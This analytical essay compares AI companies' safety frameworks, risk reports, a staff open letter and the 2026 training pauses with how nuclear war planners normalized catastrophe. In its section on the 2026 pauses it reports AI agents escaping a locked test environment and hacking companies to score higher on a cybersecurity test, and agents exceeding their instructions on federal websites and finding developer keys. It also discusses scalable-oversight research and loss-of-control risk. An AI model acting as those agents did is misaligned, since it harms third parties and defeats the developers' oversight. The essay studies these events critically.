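In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had introduced a different kind of check called a safety case, which is an argument with supporting evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model now has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Google DeepMind had already adopted safety-case reviews for models that reach its thresholds.

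A review of this kind can stop one model at a given moment. Anthropic's research threshold measures the pace of progress across many models, so there may be no single release to block. But each model in a series could pass its own review while progress across the series speeds up, and only a measure like Anthropic's would detect that.

Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear reactors and offshore oil platforms, where a regulator can reject them, but AI companies mostly judge their own. For example, Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, concluded that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used its models. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much,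 and cited its own earlier research on how badly people answer such questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could fully automate research, and within six months Anthropic was expecting such a speed-up.

The August report was longer and more cautious. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reader's guide to the 186-page report, notes that Anthropic raised the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low." It kept the risk from automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because its models had become too good for its best tests to measure. Anthropic also disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in the programs that screen for chemical and biological weapons requests. Disclosing the gap was to the company's credit, but anyone who assumed during those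 months that the screening was complete would have misjudged the risk.

### Should the companies give a number?

In February 2026 Anthropic said its new reports "quantify risk," but the ratings "very low" and "low" are words that two readers could interpret very differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "low" means a 1 percent chance of catastrophe over the period each report covers. A company that publishes three reports a year for five years would run a total risk of about 14 percent. If "low" means one in a thousand, the total is about 1.5 percent. Most people would object much more strongly to the first figure than to the second, and they cannot tell from the framework which is closer.

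OpenAI's critics have made a similar complaint. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, praises its clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together but objects that the sections on safeguards do not set a level of assurance, "so the PF [Preparedness Framework] isn't much of a commitment." OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it decides what is sufficient.

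Some critics think the problem lies in the tests that the frameworks rely on. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors halting the development of superhuman AI, describe the tests' limits in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). Testers who get a model to do something dangerous have shown that it can, but if they fail, someone more skilled may still succeed. Tests therefore give a minimum for what a model can do, not a maximum. They are also poor at predicting the next model's abilities or assessing a model that acts on its own. A framework that lets a company proceed because a model is "below" a threshold treats the minimum as the maximum. These critics think the careful language and long reports suggest more confidence than the tests can justify.

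Anthropic has accepted part of this criticism. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It acknowledged at the time that the science of evaluation was too immature to establish how large a safety margin should be.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants AI companies to calculate the odds of catastrophe, following the example of Arthur Compton, who led part of the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War. Some physicists worried then that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to the writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed him, Compton later said he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and three coauthors defined the "Compton constant" as the probability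 that a race to build highly capable AI ends in humans losing control, and estimated it at above 90 percent.

The paper also shows how much such a number depends on the task used to measure it. The coauthors had AI models play games in which a weaker model tries to supervise a stronger one, measured how the results changed with the gap in skill, and extrapolated. At one fixed skill gap, the weaker side succeeded 52 percent of the time in a debate but only about 9 percent of the time in a simulated war game. The failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 48 to about 91 percent, because nobody knows which game is most like supervising a real AI system. Even Compton's figure is doubtful, since Hans Bethe, who worked on the question, maintained that the physics had ruled out such a fire.

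Critics who call such numbers falsely precise can point to how other industries produce theirs. American regulators aim to keep serious core damage to less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers can estimate that rate because they have seen thousands of pumps and valves fail, but there are no past cases of an AI system taking control of a country to estimate from. Requiring a number could also encourage a company to adjust its assumptions until its estimate met the limit. The nuclear planners' percentages could have been adjusted in the same way, since modest changes in a few estimates were enough to double the number of weapons in an attack.

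But a company that declines to state a probability still has to guess at one. When someone at Anthropic decides that a risk is "low" and that the benefits outweigh it, that decision implies a rough probability. By leaving the number out, the company avoids looking foolishly exact, but it also avoids having to explain why that much risk is acceptable.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, proposes a compromise. Companies would first state how much risk is too much, for instance by limiting how far a model may raise the probability of a certain amount of harm. They would use that limit to set their capability thresholds, then rely mostly on those thresholds for decisions, because people can test abilities more reliably than they can estimate the odds of a disaster. The limit would then not have to be exact enough to approve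 or block a model. Outsiders could use it to ask why a capability threshold is where it is, and whether a company that moves one has also changed how much risk it will accept.

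## Do AI companies normalize catastrophe as nuclear planners did?

AI companies most resemble the nuclear planners in that their people say they carry on because a rival would otherwise do something worse. The biggest difference is that people at AI companies object more openly. By December 2026, people inside these companies, including some of the most senior, had publicly expressed alarm, and their concerns had interrupted work several times in one year.

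The answer also depends on which part of a company one compares with the planning staff. SIOP-62 was a plan for causing a catastrophe if ordered to. A frontier safety framework is a plan for avoiding one, so it is closer to the rule that two officers had to turn their keys at the same time to launch a missile. Training the next model is the closest counterpart to target planning, if AI companies have one.

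### The three signs

In an organization that has normalized a catastrophe, members know roughly what would happen, judge it terrible, and do their work by ordinary procedure.

Whether members judged the outcome terrible is the hardest thing to document at SAC and the easiest at AI companies. On July 28, 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI research might soon be largely automated and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and head of safety. GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the page that day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 533 of them from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI.

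Seventy signatories added comments. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe much more likely. David Clyde, who works at OpenAI on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, felt "quite afraid" of every path that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. These employees are in much the same position as Eden's official, who kept working despite thinking the war plans were insane.

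Only 6 percent of the signatories wrote comments, however, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to, so the comments can't be treated as a survey. Some were much milder. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes that the signatories disagree with one another.

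Some outsiders doubt that the alarm is sincere. Anthropic called for a pause in June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Skeptics in the article read such warnings as business strategy, since saying that a product may be too powerful also advertises it. That suspicion is reasonable for a chief executive's statements, but it explains the staff letter less well, because 267 of the signatories were anonymous and gained no publicity from signing, and because employees don't promote their company well by saying it is making a catastrophe more likely.

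Nuclear planners knew much more about their catastrophe than AI staff know about theirs. They could calculate that carrying out the plan would kill more than 200 million people, and the only thing they didn't know was how likely the order was to come. No single order would start an AI catastrophe, and nobody can say which model or decision would cause one or how many people would die.

Even colleagues disagree about the odds. *I read every major AI lab's safety plan*, an essay from early 2025, cites Amodei as putting the chance of a civilization-scale disaster at 10 to 25 percent. It gives the estimate of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Amodei's company, as 80 percent. Those figures are old, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He argues that the right choices can make the risks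 very small.

Amodei's most specific recent warning came in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That disaster would be far smaller than the attack planned in SIOP-62, but readers will be able to check by September 2027 whether AI agents have become capable of causing it.

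Given this much uncertainty, a reasonable person can conclude that the work is worth doing. The uncertainty also leaves more room for wishful thinking than a table of projected deaths does.

AI companies train models, test them and publish risk reports on a schedule, as ordinary procedure. The 2025 essay criticizes their frameworks for looking like the boring safety documents of any other industry, even though some insiders put the chance of disaster at 10% or higher. But we would also want calm procedure from people trying to prevent a disaster, as Louisiana's traffic plan showed.

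At least some AI staff therefore show all three signs, though their idea of the outcome is vaguer than the nuclear planners' was. We cannot tell from these signs whether habit has weakened anyone's objections.

### Are the same mechanisms at work?

In the table below, a mechanism is "documented" if companies' or employees' own words show it, and "plausible" if the conditions for it exist but there is no good evidence that it changes anyone's judgment.

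| Mechanism | Nuclear planners | AI companies | Evidence at AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous rival | The Soviet Union will attack unless it fears the reply | Someone less careful will build it first | Documented |
| A number to work with | Damage expectancy | Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Plausible |
| Leaving out what is poorly understood | Fire | Persuasion | Documented |
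| Personal stakes | A military career | Shares and salaries | Plausible |
| Specialist language | "Collateral damage" | "RSI", "OAI-HF" | Plausible |
| Jokes | Toy factories | Jokes about doom | Unsupported |

Amodei makes the argument about rivals in both of his autumn essays. In September he wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Like deterrence, this argument gives people who dread the outcome a reason to work harder, because an employee who fears badly built AI can see building it carefully as the best protection.

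But a deterrent succeeds if nobody uses it, while an AI company has to build and sell the technology it fears. Each new model gives rivals a reason to hurry. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's example more than makes up for this, because competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers.

Whether Anthropic lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether its example reduces the risk more than its competition adds to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe would be 20 percent without Anthropic. If its example makes the whole industry safer and cuts the risk by a quarter, the chance falls to 15 percent. If its competition also leaves everyone less time for safety work, and this raises the risk by a third, the chance returns to 20 percent. In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote in *Existing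 Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that, as far as they knew, Anthropic had published no analysis showing that it reduced risk overall.

The argument is also weakest for the leading company, because it sets the pace. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown.

Test scores are a looser match for damage expectancy. Both give people a technical question in place of a moral one. But planners who underestimated their weapons assigned too many of them, while developers who underestimate a model will give it too few safeguards. Test scores also measure a danger the company wants to limit, whereas the planners wanted to cause the damage they measured.

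AI companies resemble nuclear planners more closely in how they treat dangers that nobody understands well. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its March 2025 policy because the ability was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". The JSTPS gave a similar reason for leaving fire out of its damage calculations. Collman and colleagues object that a company may not leave out a danger merely because it doesn't understand it, though it may do so if it can show that the risk is small. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025, whereas OpenAI had tracked persuasion in its first framework and then dropped it. Anthropic at least published its omission, while most of the JSTPS study is still secret.

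Employees who own shares in an AI company have a strong financial motive to believe that its work is worth the risk. Karpf reports that Anthropic, as it prepared to sell shares, was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. But employees who leave can usually keep the shares they have already earned, while an officer who resigned after fifteen years gave up a career that took at least twenty to complete. Many employees also signed the letter even though a slowdown might reduce the value of their shares.

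AI staff also have a specialist language. The comments use "RSI" for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI building better AI, and Amodei uses "OAI-HF" for an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked other companies. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026) urges people to avoid "doomerism", which includes thinking about AI risk in "a quasi-religious way". That label could discourage plain speech, as defense analysts did when they treated Cohn's plain questions as ignorant. However, Cohn stopped thinking about the victims within weeks, whereas people who have worked on AI for years still write bluntly. One anonymous Google employee wanted a world where their children could have a full life and not be "wiped out".

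The comments contain hardly any jokes, but they were written for the public. Eden heard the planners' jokes in private conversations, and only similar research inside AI companies could show whether their staff use humor the same way.

Vaughan's theory partly fits AI companies. The engineers she studied relaxed a standard each time nothing went wrong, and Anthropic loosened several commitments as its models approached them. Collman and colleagues noticed that a later version of Anthropic's 2023 policy also dropped a promise to manage "our plans and finances to support a pause in model training", although the company did not drop the commitment to pause itself until a year or so later. Giving up the preparations makes a pause more expensive and therefore less likely. However, the theory fits OpenAI's behavior in 2026 poorly, because the company stopped work after incidents that had done little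 damage.

Clarke's idea of a fantasy document fits some parts of the frameworks better than others. Collman and colleagues accuse companies of implicitly claiming an understanding they don't have. Some of the companies' promises have a precedent, since they already screen requests for dangerous content, with some failures. But there is no precedent for keeping control of an AI system far more capable than the people overseeing it. Even so, a framework gives less false comfort if it admits its gaps.

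### What AI staff can do that planners could not

Major Hering lost his career for asking one question in writing. By contrast, 867 people in the AI industry publicly signed a statement in July 2026 that the industry might lose control of its products, and their bosses signed it too. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed another letter that year, urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or to run weapons without human control.

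This freedom has limits. Nearly a quarter of those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* that first day did so anonymously, so some of them probably feared consequences. Worried staff can also resign, and Siddiqui (2026) mentions resignations at OpenAI in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. But if the most worried people leave, the remaining staff will be calmer on average even if nobody changes their mind. Collman and colleagues list "the exodus of the most concerned" among the effects of pressure on the companies.

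Outsiders can read the frameworks and risk reports, whereas the government never declassified a SIOP. But they still see only what the company selects. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", which he gave as a reason to let independent evaluators work inside the company.

AI could also bring benefits that a war plan could not, since the SIOP at best left the world as it was. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. Someone who expects such cures can accept some danger without having become numb to it, though most of the people exposed to the danger have had no say in accepting it.

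### What stopped in 2026, and for how long

On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said it had forced the company to pause training.

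Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) indicates that the pause was only partial. OpenAI then launched another major model, GPT-6 Astra, by early September. Siddiqui reports that demand was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. In the same period, Altman told staff he was considering a joint voluntary pause with other companies.

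OpenAI stopped again in September. It had disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. They apparently exposed no private information. (Condon calls this the second pause in three months and dates the first to July, so he seems to count the July and August reports as one.)

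OpenAI stopped training even though these incidents did little harm. According to Condon, the company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

Work resumed with some changes. In October OpenAI said its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It also built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These changes make an escape less likely but do not limit how capable the next model may be.

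Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Giving up a product costs money, so the decision is better evidence of concern than an essay or a signature. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks for a new model.

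Anthropic's Amodei thought slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By September 2026, he wanted companies to slow their progress, though not to halt training. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and the evaluators have since started work.

In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include a "speed limit" on AI building better AI, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

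Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets the government to write rules that suit it. The charge has some merit, because a rich company can afford audits more easily than a small one, and if everyone slows down together, the leader stays in front. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a rule can benefit Anthropic and still reduce the danger, so his interest in the rules does not settle whether he is right.

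The staff letter produced more support than action. It asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI research, but did not ask it to slow the research. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement from OpenAI endorsing the idea. In a September letter, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the companies to slow down together, calling coordination "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe" (New York State Assembly, 2026). The White House also agreed with China to share information on AI dangers. The companies say they cannot slow down without the government, but according to Condon, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

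In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings. The filing did not require the companies to stop work. Nobody could have brought a similar case against SAC, because its estimates of deaths were secret. The suit may lead executives to say less in public, which would make it harder to know what they believe.

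### Routine warnings, or institutions still responding to alarm?

A pessimist could argue that the warnings themselves have become routine. In January Amodei called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to build its own successors might make humans more likely to lose control. It also reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More warnings followed in September and November, and the companies kept releasing stronger models.

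Grace Atwood, who works at Anthropic, gives the best description of this pattern from inside in her comment on the letter, where she wrote that safety gets "momentary attention before it's right back to the race again". Warning the public may even make it easier for those who do it to continue the work, if they feel that they have done their part by speaking up, but the comments cannot show whether this happens.

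An optimist could answer that AI companies have not become numb to catastrophe. Eden's official stopped wanting to shake colleagues after a couple of weeks, but AI staff are still trying to alarm theirs, and some of the people in charge agree with them. SAC never suspended target planning over someone's horror at an estimate of deaths, whereas OpenAI stopped training over incidents that hurt nobody, changed how it trains models and withheld one that was nearly ready to sell.

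The optimist better explains how companies respond to particular incidents, and the pessimist better explains the race as a whole. Alarm has changed the conditions under which companies build AI and caused short delays, but it has not yet led any company to give up its place in the race.

In this respect, AI companies resemble the presidents who read the nuclear planners' estimates more than the planners in Omaha. Kennedy, Nixon and Carter asked for more options rather than a smaller plan. *Pacing the Frontier* likewise asks for "the option to buy time", which a company can support without slowing down. Cheney's review went further because he had the authority to insist on cuts and his main adversary was collapsing. No AI company has authority over its competitors, which are getting faster.
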